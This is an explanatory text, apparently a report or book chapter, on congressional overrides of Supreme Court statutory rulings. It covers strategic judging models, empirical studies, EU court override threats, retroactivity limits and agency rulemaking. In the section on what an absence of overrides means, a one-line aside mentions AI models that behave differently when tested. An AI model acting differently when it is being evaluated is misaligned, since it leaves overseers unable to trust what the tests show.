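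In the breastfeeding cases, judges would have had to decide what discrimination "because of sex" means without relying on *Gilbert*. In *Gross*, the Court would have started from the rule Congress adopted in 1991. Contrary evidence could rebut either presumption, for example evidence that Congress wrote the override as an exception to a rule it otherwise accepted.

Textualists raise the main objection. They hold that judges should apply the words Congress enacted and give little or no weight to what its members said they wanted. A presumption could extend an override beyond what a majority was willing to pass. When Congress overrode *Lorance*, it considered broader wording and left it out. A court that applied the override to promotions would give the House something it had failed to get in negotiations.

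Widiss replies that a textualist could use the presumptions too. The judge would still interpret the statute's words, but without assuming that an earlier court had understood them correctly. She adds that if Congress had to reject every argument behind a decision and amend every related law, its members would have more to fight over and would pass fewer overrides. The presumptions might also accomplish little, since a judge who likes the old reading could reread the statute and adopt it again. Widiss accepts this, but thinks it would help if judges had to give a reason other than Congress's silence.

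The first presumption is easier to defend for *Gilbert* than for *Lorance*. In 1978 Congress changed the definition of sex discrimination itself and wrote that it was "not limited to" pregnancy and the related conditions listed in the statute. A judge who reads those words closely has good reason to discard the reasoning in *Gilbert*, even without consulting a committee report.

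## Judges who anticipate being overridden

Judges can sometimes foresee that Congress would override one reading of a statute, and choose another. Economists and political scientists study this with separation-of-powers models, which treat statutory interpretation as a game between a court, a legislature and a president. If the models are right, a count of overrides leaves out every case in which judges chose a different reading to avoid being overridden.

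### How the model works

In 1988, Brian Marks worked out the conditions under which Congress would be unable to reverse a ruling. Rafael Gely and Pablo Spiller extended this in 1990 by assuming that the Court knows these conditions and plans around them. William Eskridge applied the idea to civil rights law in 1991, and in 1992 John Ferejohn and Barry Weingast added the legislature that originally passed the statute.

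In this example, every possible reading of an unclear labor statute lies on a line from 0 (best for employers) to 10 (best for unions). Each player has a favorite point on the line and likes other points less the further they are from it. The House wants 4 and the president wants 7. The example ignores Congress's power to pass a bill over a veto, and it leaves out the Senate, which would make no difference if its favorite point were between 4 and 7.

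The Court moves first, by choosing a reading. The House then passes a bill or does nothing, and the president signs or vetoes any bill it passes. If no bill becomes law, the ruling stands. Everyone knows what everyone else wants, and passing a bill takes no effort.

We can solve such a game by starting from the end. Suppose the Court has ruled 6. The House wants to move the law down toward 4, but the president would veto that. The president wants to move it up to 7, but the House wouldn't pass such a bill. The same is true of every ruling from 4 to 7, so this range is the gridlock interval.

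Now suppose the Court wants 9 and rules 9. The president wants 7, two points away, and so will sign any bill between 5 and 9. The House passes 5, the lowest point the president will accept, and the Court ends up four points from its goal. It would have done better to rule 7, as the table shows.

| Court rules | President would sign | House passes | Final law | Distance from the Court's 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
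| 6 | 6 to 8 | Nothing | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | Only 7 | Nothing | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Ruling 7 is the equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by acting differently, given how the others would respond. The House does so well in the table because it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Congressional Control or Judicial Independence* (Spiller and Gely, 1990) instead has the House and Senate bargain, without specifying how. With the same numbers, overriding a ruling of 9 could then produce any outcome from 5 to 7. The Court would still have no reason to rule above 7.

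Suppose a statute set policy at 4.5, as a compromise between an earlier House and an earlier president. A Court that wants 6 rules 6, misreading the statute by 1.5 points. The House would gladly restore 4.5, but the current president also prefers 6 and would veto the bill, so the error stands.

A correct reading can also be overridden. If the old compromise was at 8.5 and the Court rules 8.5, the House and president will move the law to 5.5. Judges who cared only about honoring the old compromise would do better to rule 7, which is closer to 8.5 than 5.5 is. Judges can therefore behave strategically without having political goals of their own.

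In practice, the interval depends on the rules for passing bills. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. If the 100 senators are ordered from left to right, a bill that moves the law to the left therefore needs the 60th senator's vote, and a bill that moves it to the right needs the 41st's. A ruling between those two senators' positions is safe even if the House and the president both dislike it. A conservative president's veto can extend the interval to the right as far as the 67th senator, whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Uribe and colleagues relied mainly on a model that combines the filibuster and the veto in this way.

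### What an absence of overrides means

In the model, the Court never rules outside the gridlock interval, so Congress never overrides it. This is true of a Court that reads every statute correctly and of one that misreads every statute by as much as it can get away with. Few overrides therefore need not mean few errors. (Developers of AI systems have a related problem with models that behave differently under test.)

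The interval can also widen without anyone noticing. If the House moves from 4 to 2 and the president from 7 to 9, the Court that wants 9 can set the law at 9 instead of settling for 7. The law is then two points further from the compromise at 4.5, but there are still no overrides. The decline in overrides after 1998 could hide a change like this.

Labor law shows how hard it is to interpret Congress's failure to override the Court. By the late 1980s, Congress had made only two major amendments to the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, in 1947 and 1959. The membership of Congress changed a good deal after the war, and so did the Court's tendency to side with unions. Spiller and Gely take the lack of legislation as a sign that the Court stayed close to what each Congress would have wanted. But the House and Senate may have been too far apart to agree on any correction. Spiller and Gely's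 own results suggest that this was often the case in the 1960s and 1980s.

Congress does override rulings, so the simple model is wrong as it stands. One reason overrides happen is that judges can't know what Congress will do. *Wards Cove* survived in 1990 by a single vote in the Senate, and Congress overrode it a year later. No justice could have predicted this with much confidence.

Legislatures also change after the Court has ruled. Marks built his model around *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), in which the Court held that a ban on sex discrimination in education covered only the particular program that received federal money, not the whole college. Bills to reverse the decision stalled while Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats won the chamber in the 1986 elections, and Congress overrode the decision in 1988 over President Reagan's veto. By then the ruling, which had been inside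 the interval in 1984, was outside it. The long delays before many updating overrides fit this explanation well, since a court can't plan for a Congress that hasn't been elected yet.

Some judges don't try to avoid an override, and some even invite one from Congress. *Inviting Congressional Action*, Lori Hausegger and Lawrence Baum's study of the Court's 1986–1990 terms, treats these invitations as a challenge to two influential theories of the Court's behavior. Other judges believe the law leaves them no choice. The six justices in the majority in *TVA v. Hill* stopped the dam even though Justice Powell predicted an override, which makes sense if they thought their job was to apply the text.

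The model also leaves out the effort of legislating. Suppose neither the House nor the president will bother with a bill unless it improves on the ruling by more than one point. The safe range in the example then grows from 4–7 to 3–8, and the Court that wants 9 can rule 8. Judges therefore have more freedom when Congress is busy, even if nobody's opinions have changed.

### Evidence from the Supreme Court

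According to the attitudinal model, the main rival to the strategic account, justices vote for the policy they sincerely prefer, because they have life tenure and other politicians can do little to them. To compare the two accounts, researchers have to find out whether justices vote differently when Congress is in a position to override them.

Segal (1997), in *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts*, analyzed justices' votes in statutory cases from 1947 to 1992. A few of his tests showed justices adjusting to Congress, but most did not, and direct comparisons clearly favored the attitudinal model, in which justices vote according to their own policy preferences. He concluded that the justices' behavior was overwhelmingly sincere and that it was rational.

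In the worked example, a Court that wants 9 loses two points for certain if it rules 7. If it rules 9, it loses four points if Congress overrides it and nothing otherwise. It should therefore rule 9 unless the chance of an override is above one half. For an average statutory ruling in the period Segal studied, that chance was probably below one in ten. The figure may be low partly because justices held back in the riskiest cases, but it would have to understate the risk greatly for the chance in an ordinary case to be near one half.

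Spiller and Gely's 1990 paper, published in a journal in 1992, is the main early evidence on the other side. They collected 171 Supreme Court decisions on the National Labor Relations Act from 1949 to 1987 and calculated the share that favored the union each year. They measured what Congress wanted using the voting scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gave the chairs of the House and Senate labor committees.

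In the model, at most one chair influences the Court at a time. If the Court is more pro-union than both chairs, only the more pro-union chair limits it, and if it lies between them, neither does. An ordinary regression assumes that both chairs always have some influence, so Spiller and Gely instead estimated how likely each situation was in each year. The ordinary regression did poorly. In their preferred version of the three-part model, the Court was free to follow its own preferences about half the time, and one chair or the other limited it the rest of the time. A ten-point rise in the relevant score went with roughly a five-point rise in the percentage of pro-union decisions.

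This version explained 49 per cent of the variation from year to year, but 171 cases over 39 years is fewer than five a year, so a single decision could move the annual figure by 20 points or more. The researchers also had to infer what the Court wanted partly from the decisions they were trying to explain, which makes a good fit easier to get. In years when the Court was more pro-union than either chair, the chair's score had no significant effect, although it should have constrained the Court. The researchers suggest they may have put some years in the wrong group, because committee chairs don't fully control Congress.

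In 2003 Mario Bergara, Barak Richman and Spiller applied the same approach to Segal's data. According to *Strategic Judicial Decision Making*, a survey of the field by Spiller and Gely (2007), the 2003 study found that Congress often, but not always, limited the Court, and that the Court seemed to respond strategically when it did. The study also found that justices' own ideologies mattered, as Segal had said. Both studies used the same votes, so their disagreement has to come from how the researchers analyzed them.

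The studies differ in how they treat the years when the Court faced no threat of override. If Congress constrains the Court only in some years, averaging over all years makes Congress's influence look small. The studies also differ in who they assume could block a bill. The gridlock interval depends on whether committee chairs, party leaders or ordinary members have the final say, so the same justice in the same year can be safe from override under one assumption and at risk under another.

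Researchers also have trouble putting justices and politicians on the same ideological scale. They often infer justices' preferences from their votes, but a justice who has been holding back for years will then look like a moderate with no reason to hold back. Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman tried to solve this in *The Constrained Court* (2011) by using the positions that presidents and members of Congress had taken on the same cases the justices decided. They found that the justices responded both to legal principles, such as respect for precedent, and to changes in Congress and the presidency. Some of the response to Congress and the presidency probably has little to do with overrides, because the data include constitutional cases, in which an ordinary statute can't undo the ruling.

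Politicians have other ways to put pressure on the Court. Spiller and Gely's survey cites evidence that Congress uses the Court's budget to show approval or disapproval. Justices also choose their cases, so they may avoid a conflict with Congress by declining to hear a case, which a study of votes would miss.

The two camps disagree less than their debate suggests. Segal and his co-author Harold Spaeth wrote in 2002 that it should "hardly be surprising that institutional structures matter." They also reported that Eskridge, the strategic model's best-known advocate, had concluded that the Court had ignored legislative preferences since the 1950s. The strategic camp claims only that Congress limits the Court some of the time. It seems that most votes on statutes are sincere and that justices sometimes move toward Congress's position when an override looks likely, but nobody has a reliable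 estimate of how often.

### Override threats against the EU court

The model predicts that courts will be more cautious where legislation is easier to pass. Robert Cooter and Tom Ginsburg compared 21 countries in 1996 and found that courts had less discretion where the legislature could override them easily and where one disciplined party dominated the government.

On this view, the Court of Justice of the European Union should have a lot of freedom because its rulings are hard to override. The European Commission normally has to propose a new law to change the Court's reading of an ordinary EU law, and the European Parliament and enough national governments have to approve it. Changing the Court's reading of an EU treaty requires every national government to agree to amend the treaty.

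Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla argued in 2008 that the threat of being overridden or disobeyed by governments influenced the European Court of Justice. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell replied in 2012 that overrides were too difficult for the threat of one to be credible.

European researchers have an advantage in this debate because they can see where governments stood on the exact point at issue, instead of guessing from a general ideology score. When a national court asks the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, any member state can submit written observations on the question. *Coding observations of the Member States and judgments of the Court* (Naurin, Cramér and colleagues, 2013) records these observations and the Court's answers from 1997 to 2008.

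*Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin, 2016) found a strong correlation between the rulings of the Court of Justice of the EU and the political signals it received from governments. The paper found that the pattern fitted the threat of an override and went beyond what would be expected if judges were only agreeing with governments that had the better legal argument.

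Larsson and Naurin's explanation centers on uncertainty. Judges don't know exactly where the gridlock interval ends, so cautious ones look for signs of a possible override, such as many governments taking the same side. But they will sometimes misjudge the risk, giving way when no override was coming or provoking one they didn't expect. Larsson and Naurin therefore call the possibility of override "a fairly blunt mechanism" for balancing a court's independence and accountability. Their explanation weakens Stone Sweet and Brunell's objection, because an unlikely override can still worry a judge who can't tell how unlikely it is.

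Larsson's thesis, *Minoritarian Activism*, adds that governments often split between those with more socially regulated economies and those with more liberal ones. These splits protect the court, but governments do retaliate when they are united enough. The court also tries to persuade reluctant governments by citing its own precedents, which would make little sense if only the number of votes against it mattered.

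In the override model, disagreement between governments widens the gridlock interval and gives judges more freedom. *Judicious judging*, a 2022 conference paper, disputes this, arguing that a court depends on a reputation for being above politics, which it risks by deciding a question that bitterly divides people. If so, the court should be more careful when governments disagree, even though they are then least able to override it. The two theories predict opposite behavior in the same cases, so comparing them there is a better test than asking whether politics matters at all.

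### Should judges pay attention to the threat?

Naurin notes in *'As you were saying'* that evidence of judges listening to governments raises concerns about the EU court's independence. A government that loses a case would like to think that the judges based their decision on the law rather than on how likely it was to be overridden.

Anticipating an override and waiting for one lead to different results. In the example, the Court gets 7 by anticipating the override, whereas Congress would have enacted 5. Members of Congress also never have to vote, so the public doesn't find out that the Court and the elected branches disagreed. These differences weaken the defense that anticipation saves time by giving Congress a reading it will accept instead of one it would change anyway.

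The law professor Einer Elhauge argues that judges faced with an unclear statute should first look for good evidence of what the current legislature could enact. If they can't find any, they should sometimes choose the reading most likely to make the legislature respond, even if another reading is more likely to match what the legislature wants. He calls this a preference-eliciting default. It usually means ruling against the side with better access to legislators, since that side can get a mistake corrected.

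The rule of lenity tells judges to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. In *United States v. Santos*, four justices relied on it to favor a narrow reading, and Congress soon corrected them. A mistake in the government's favor would probably have lasted, because defendants hardly ever get Congress to override a ruling.

Suppose there are 100 unclear criminal statutes, and judges have no idea whether Congress wants the broad or the narrow reading of each. If they always choose the same reading, they will be wrong about 50 times, whichever one they choose. Suppose also that prosecutors can get 60 per cent of the mistakes against them corrected, while defendants can get none corrected. Always choosing the broad reading then leaves about 50 mistakes, and always choosing the narrow one leaves about 20.

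The method depends heavily on Congress's ability to act. If prosecutors can get only 10 per cent of the mistakes corrected, 45 remain, hardly better than 50. And if judges have some evidence that Congress wants the broad reading in 60 of the 100 cases, the narrow reading leaves 54 lasting mistakes and the broad one only 40. The decline in overrides since 1998 therefore weakens the case for eliciting defaults, though less so in criminal law, where prosecutors have a better chance than most of getting Congress to act. Other reasons for lenity, such as giving people fair warning of what is a crime, don't depend on Congress.

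Many textualists think judges should ignore the threat of an override. Congress enacted the compromise at 4.5, and today's House and president can change it only by passing a new law. A judge who shifts the reading to suit them is in effect amending the statute without a vote. Ignoring the threat also makes errors easier to detect, because a judge who openly rules 9 gives Congress something to object to.

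This argument is strongest if judges who ignore Congress follow the statute. If the attitudinal model is right, many of them follow their own politics instead, so a Court that wants 9 will rule 9 whether the statute means 9 or 4.5. The threat of an override would at least have brought that ruling down to 7.

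## Harms that a later statute cannot undo

When Congress overrides a ruling, the people who lost under the old reading usually get nothing, even if every court follows the new statute. American courts presume that a new statute governs only events after it takes effect, and the Constitution sometimes forbids Congress from making a statute retroactive.

### Rulings reach back and statutes reach forward

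In legal theory, a court that interprets a statute explains what the statute has meant since Congress passed it. Other courts therefore apply the interpretation to every case still open, however old the events. An override changes the statute, so it normally applies only from its effective date.

Roadway Express fired two garage mechanics, Rivers and Davison, in 1986. They sued under the civil rights law of 1866, claiming that the company had fired them because of their race. At the time, the appeals court for their region read that law as covering dismissals. In June 1989, before their trial, the Supreme Court decided in *Patterson* that the law did not cover most of what happens after a worker is hired, and the trial judge dismissed the claim. The judge also rejected their claim under Title VII, finding that the company had fired them for other reasons. In November 1991, while they were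 appealing, Congress amended the 1866 law to cover dismissals. In *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994), the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, that the amendment didn't apply to them, so the 1989 ruling still governed their 1986 dismissals.

### The test for retroactivity

The Court explained its general approach in another case the same day. A coworker had repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at a plastic-bag factory in Texas, and she resigned in 1986. The trial judge agreed that the harassment was serious but awarded her nothing, because Title VII then offered little money beyond back pay and the judge did not think the harassment had forced her to resign. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which became law during her appeal, allowed damages in cases like hers.

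Stevens, in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), gave judges a test with two steps:

1. Did Congress expressly state which events the statute covers? If so, the court follows that instruction.
2. If not, would applying the statute to earlier events take away a right that someone had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or add duties to a completed transaction? If so, the statute does not cover those events unless Congress clearly intended it to.

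Many new laws pass this test and apply to old disputes. Courts can usually apply new rules about procedure, or about which court hears a case, without changing what anyone owes for past conduct. The 1991 act's right to a jury trial would have applied to any later trial of Landgraf's claim if Congress had not tied it to the new damages. Those damages failed at the second step because, although harassment was already illegal in 1984, the company would have owed money that it had not owed before.

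The mechanics had a stronger argument than Landgraf, because the provision they relied on overrode a ruling and hers did not. They argued that Congress had restored the law as the lower courts understood it in 1986, so applying it to them would surprise nobody. Stevens acknowledged the argument's "equitable appeal" but refused to make an exception for restorative statutes, since Congress may dislike a ruling and still want to change the law only for the future.

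The history of the act supported him. The 1990 bill would have applied retroactively from the date of *Patterson*, and President Bush cited its "unfair retroactivity rules" as one reason for his veto. The version that passed contained no such rules, and its stated purpose was "expanding" civil rights laws instead of "restoring" them. The same change of wording later hurt Lilly Ledbetter. Dropping retroactivity was probably one of the concessions needed to pass the act.

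### Three effective dates

Congress excluded from the Civil Rights Act of 1991 any disparate impact suit filed before March 1975 and first decided after October 1983. The exclusion was meant to cover only the suit against Wards Cove, so the cannery workers whose defeat had prompted much of the act could not use the law.

The ADA Amendments Act took effect on 1 January 2009, about three months after it became law. Federal appeals courts held that it did not cover earlier conduct. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that if Congress had only been clarifying the old law, it would have made no sense to leave the law unclear for another three months. Someone fired in December 2008 therefore had to meet the strict standard from *Sutton* and *Toyota*, even if a judge heard the case in 2012.

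Congress took the opposite approach in the Ledbetter Act. The act states that it takes effect as if enacted on 28 May 2007, the day before the ruling, and that it applies to pay discrimination claims pending on or after that date. This is the kind of express instruction that *Landgraf* requires, and it saved many claims that the ruling would have ended.

The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act did not revive Ledbetter's own pay discrimination claim. The jury had awarded her more than $3 million, which the trial judge cut to $360,000, mostly because of a legal cap on damages. An appeals court threw out the award, the Supreme Court agreed, and her case was over before Congress acted. Goodyear never paid her any of the award.

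Backdating was probably easier to defend in 2009 than it would have been in 2008. Employers had relied on *Ledbetter* for only 20 months, but had been making decisions under *Sutton* for more than nine years. Employers' groups had also helped negotiate the 2008 act, and might have withdrawn their support if it had exposed their members to claims over those decisions.

### What Congress cannot reopen

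Congress can overcome the presumption with one clear sentence, but it cannot order courts to reopen a case that has ended. The Court established this in a suit that a group of investors filed in 1987, accusing a company of fraud in selling its stock. On 20 June 1991, the Court decided in another case that such suits must begin within one year of discovering the fraud and three years of the fraud itself. The trial judge dismissed the investors' suit in August, and the judgment became final 30 days later because they did not appeal. On 19 December, Congress restored the old deadlines for suits already filed and told courts to reinstate those they had dismissed.

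Congress acted in six months, which is extraordinarily quick by its standards, but that was about three months too late for these investors. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, Inc.* (1995), seven Supreme Court justices agreed that the investors' case had to stay closed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives courts the power to decide cases conclusively, subject only to review by higher courts. He pointed to the 1780s, when state legislatures often set aside judgments and a Pennsylvania council complained that "favour and partiality" determined who got this help.

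An appeals court, by contrast, must apply a valid retroactive law to any case still before it. Investors in the same position who had appealed could therefore benefit from the new law. The outcome could depend on whether an investor had paid for an appeal that looked hopeless in August 1991.

Since then, the Court has kept the rule about final judgments but given Congress more freedom over cases still open. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), it upheld a law that let victims of terrorism collect about $1.75 billion from assets of Iran's central bank and identified their lawsuit by its docket number. In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), it upheld a law that told courts to dismiss any suit about one piece of land in Michigan, where a tribe had built a casino. Six years earlier, the Court had allowed David Patchak's suit about that land to continue. The justices who upheld the law did not agree on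 a majority opinion. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented in both cases because he thought Congress was deciding who would win.

The Constitution also bans *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time or increase the punishment afterwards. If the Court reads a criminal statute too narrowly, Congress can widen it, but prosecutors cannot use the wider version against people who acted before the change. After *Santos*, for example, Congress could broaden the meaning of "proceeds" only for money laundering committed after the new law took effect.

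In January 2026, a unanimous Supreme Court applied the ban on retroactive punishment more widely in *Ellingburg v. United States*. A judge had ordered Holsey Ellingburg to pay his victim $7,567.25 under an act that Congress passed after his crime. The Court held that such payments are punishment, even though they also compensate victims. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would extend the ban to any coercive penalty for a public wrong, including many that Congress calls civil. If a majority agreed, Congress would find it much harder to apply an override retroactively when a federal agency enforces it through fines.

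### Burmah Oil and the War Damage Act

The British Parliament has much more power to change the law retroactively, because British courts cannot strike down its acts. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the Crown owed the company compensation. Before any court had fixed the amount, Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for such lawful wartime destruction, past and future, and required courts to dismiss pending claims.

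The ruling concerned judge-made law, not a statute, so the 1965 act does not count as an override. But it does show what can go wrong when a legislature can freely pass retroactive laws. The government lost a case and then used its majority in Parliament to avoid paying.

### The losses that remain

Four kinds of loss can survive an override: claims barred by a final judgment, claims people never brought, harms money cannot repair, and choices others made relying on the ruling.

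Final judgments like the one that ended the investors' claim in *Plaut* keep accumulating while Congress deliberates. The median override comes more than four and a half years after the ruling, and by then many of the people who lost under it will have run out of appeals.

Claims that people never brought are nearly impossible to count, because a worker whose lawyer tells her she has no case leaves no court record. *AT&T v. Hulteen* (2009) gives some idea of what such workers lose. Before Congress overrode *Gilbert*, AT&T gave employees less pension credit for pregnancy leave than for other medical leave. *Gilbert* made this look lawful, and the override covered only later leave. Noreen Hulteen, who had lost seven months of credit, challenged her pension after she retired, decades after taking the leave. The Court held that AT&T could keep paying the smaller amount. It added that the Ledbetter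 Act did not help her, because AT&T's decision was not illegal discrimination when the company made it.

Prison is a clear example of a harm that money cannot repair. Federal law adds extra years for using a gun in a violent crime, and many more for a "second or subsequent" conviction. In 1993 the Supreme Court applied the longer term even to first-time offenders whom a jury convicted of several such counts at one trial, so their 25-year terms ran one after another. According to the Court's *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), Congress overrode that reading in the First Step Act of 2018. The shorter terms also apply to crimes committed before the act, but only if the offender had no valid sentence when it passed.

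Daniel Rutherford committed two armed robberies in 2003, when he was 25, taking a watch and about $1,300 worth of other jewelry and cash. The judge sentenced him to 42 and a half years. Two gun counts accounted for 32 of those years, 7 for one and 25 for the other. Today the minimum for the two together would be 14 years. Rutherford asked for compassionate release, which lets a judge shorten a sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons". A 2023 policy from the federal Sentencing Commission let judges consider a change in the law if the prisoner had an unusually long sentence and had served at least ten years. The Supreme Court rejected that policy by six votes to three in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), reasoning that Congress had deliberately left old sentences alone.

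The Marshall Project (2026) reports that judges granted compassionate release 481 times in fiscal year 2024. In nearly 100 of those cases, they cited a long sentence and a change in the law. The *Rutherford* decision will probably prevent most releases on these grounds.

Congress could still help Rutherford, because the ban on *ex post facto* laws does not stop it from shortening sentences. If he had received 14 years instead of 32 for the gun counts, his total sentence would be about 24 and a half years. He cannot have served more than 23, so he has not yet begun the extra 18. The harm from a sentence like this becomes irreparable gradually, and a late correction can still help the prisoner a great deal.

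Tony Hewitt, a bank robber originally sentenced to more than 325 years, was luckier. After 2018, an unrelated ruling led a judge to set aside his later sentence. The Court held that he therefore counted as not yet sentenced and could receive the shorter terms.

People also rely on rulings, so correcting one may only move the loss to someone else. In 1862 the Court held that a Mexican land grant in California was void. A man named Frisbie and others lost title to land they had occupied and thought they owned, and settlers, including a man named Whitney, moved in to claim it as public land. Congress then allowed Frisbie's group to acquire the land, and the Court upheld that law in *Frisbie v. Whitney* (1870). Stevens described the law as a narrow statute to correct an error. It was fairer to Frisbie, but Whitney, who had relied on the 1862 ruling, lost his claim.

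### Are the limits fair?

People need to be able to find out what the law is before they act, and they buy property and sign contracts on the assumption that it will not change retroactively. Stevens adds that a legislature can upset these expectations suddenly, without considering individual circumstances, and may be tempted to use retroactive laws against unpopular groups. If Congress must state clearly that a law applies retroactively, it at least has to consider the unfairness first.

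These reasons don't apply well to some overrides. When Roadway fired the two mechanics in 1986, it couldn't have relied on a 1989 ruling. Reliance on a misreading is a serious objection only for conduct between the ruling and the override. Courts could presume that a restorative override covers conduct before the ruling but not conduct in that interval. That presumption would have let Rivers and Davison use the 1991 amendment without disturbing anyone who had planned around *Patterson*.

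Judges would then have to decide which overrides are restorative, and one act can restore some rules while creating others. Congress can also write a retroactive clause itself, as it tried to do in 1990, but every such clause gives opponents another reason to vote against the bill. A legislator might reasonably accept a correction that helps only future workers if the alternative is no correction.

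The people who lose out under this compromise are often those who exposed the misreading. Ledbetter spent years in court and then campaigned for the act that bears her name, but other workers got the benefit. A worker who expects that result has less reason to take a difficult case to the Supreme Court.

### Stays and injunctions

Courts can prevent some of these losses by stopping events while a legal question is open. A stay suspends a court's order during an appeal, and an injunction orders someone to do something or not to do it. Before granting either, judges generally ask whether the applicant is likely to win, whether refusing would cause irreparable harm, how granting it would affect the other side, and what the public interest requires.

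In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, expressed the main tradeoff as a formula. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win, H₁ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose that flooding a valley would do 20 units of harm and delaying a dam would do one. The formula favors an injunction if the chance that the dam is unlawful exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Courts rarely go that far, because they normally expect the plaintiff to show a good chance of winning.

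Congress can also correct an injunction more easily than an award of damages. Stevens explains that courts apply a new statute to an injunction even during an appeal, because an injunction governs future conduct. In 1852 the Court ordered the owners of a bridge at Wheeling to raise or remove it because it obstructed boats on the Ohio River. Congress then declared the bridge lawful, and the Court let it stay.

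Injunctions now give less protection to people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. Everyone else has to join a class action or bring their own case.

Stays and injunctions also do little once the Supreme Court has ruled, because the Court does not suspend its decisions for years while Congress decides whether to override them. In *TVA v. Hill*, the ruling itself prevented the flooding of the valley. If the majority had agreed with Justice Powell, TVA could have flooded the valley before Congress voted, and no override could have restored it. A misreading that forbids something is therefore often easier to correct than one that permits it. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice between a system that stops when its instructions are unclear and one that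 goes ahead. But stopping can also do irreparable harm, for example if a court wrongly keeps a drug off the market and patients die waiting for it.

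## Agencies as a faster layer of correction

Federal agencies, the departments and commissions that run the programs Congress creates, can often change how a statute works without waiting for Congress to amend it. From 1984 to 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. After 2005, an agency could also replace a reading that a court had adopted. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Agencies still win most of their cases, but they have lost much of their power to correct the courts.

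### How an agency makes a rule

Congress often authorizes an agency to issue rules, which have the force of law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and then publish a final version. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later if it is a major rule, which generally means that it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. A White House office also reviews the most important rules from most agencies.

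No committee chair or filibuster can stop an agency rule. Congress can reject one only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. Agencies published more than 27,000 rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 1,177 major ones.

In an emergency, an agency can issue a rule first and ask for comments afterwards. GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules in those twelve years without first publishing a proposal. Agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19.

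Agencies can't correct court rulings this way under every statute. The EEOC, for example, can issue only procedural rules under Title VII, so it could not have restored the law after *Wards Cove* or *Ledbetter* by itself.

### How long a rule takes

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary considerably. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and measures the time from a rule's first appearance on the government's public agenda to its final publication. The median was 401 days. Nearly half the rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years.

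Other estimates are higher. The campaign group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for rules of similar importance, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found an average of about four years for 16 rules, but the sample was not representative. All these figures are compatible, because a few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median. Cato thinks agencies face too few obstacles and Public Citizen thinks they face too many, so each had a view to support.

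The median override came 4.64 years after the ruling, so a typical major rule looks about four times as fast. For overrides meant to correct a misreading, the median was just under two and a half years, which makes the agency only about twice as fast. Even this comparison slightly overstates agencies' speed, because the time for an override is counted from the ruling, while the time for a rule leaves out how long the agency took to notice a problem and decide to act.

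An agency's speed also depends on the president's priorities. The Obama administration finished 61 major rules under its health care and financial reform laws in about two years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which expects industry to fight nearly everything it proposes, issued four rules in Cato's ten-year period, which took an average of ten years each.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

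A faster procedure helps little if courts reject the result. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court gave agencies considerable protection against such rejections. The Clean Air Act set strict conditions for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution. In 1981, under a new president, the EPA dropped its earlier reading of that term and let states treat a whole factory as one source. A company could then add a furnace without meeting the conditions if it cut emissions elsewhere in the factory.

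The Court upheld the new reading with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether the statute clearly answered the question. If it did not, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another reading seemed better.

*Chevron* did not settle whether an agency could depart from a court's earlier interpretation of a statute. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that internet service over cable was partly a "telecommunications service". Two years later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified it as only an "information service", which the law regulates much more lightly. The appeals court followed its own precedent instead. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. It held that a court's earlier reading bound an agency only if the court had found the statute clear. The Court reasoned that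 if every earlier reading were binding, the meaning of an unclear statute would depend on whether a court or the agency interpreted it first.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that this let executive officials reverse judges. In the correction loop, an agency could now make a change that would otherwise require an amendment. But the Court was less willing to let agencies replace its own readings. In *United States v. Home Concrete* (2012), it refused to let the Treasury displace a 1958 Supreme Court decision on how long the government has to challenge certain tax returns. Congress overrode *Home Concrete* in 2015.

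*Loper Bright* was a challenge to a rule that made the owners of herring boats pay for the observers on board. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. He wrote that if a reading of a statute "is not the best, it is not permissible," so judges must find the best one.

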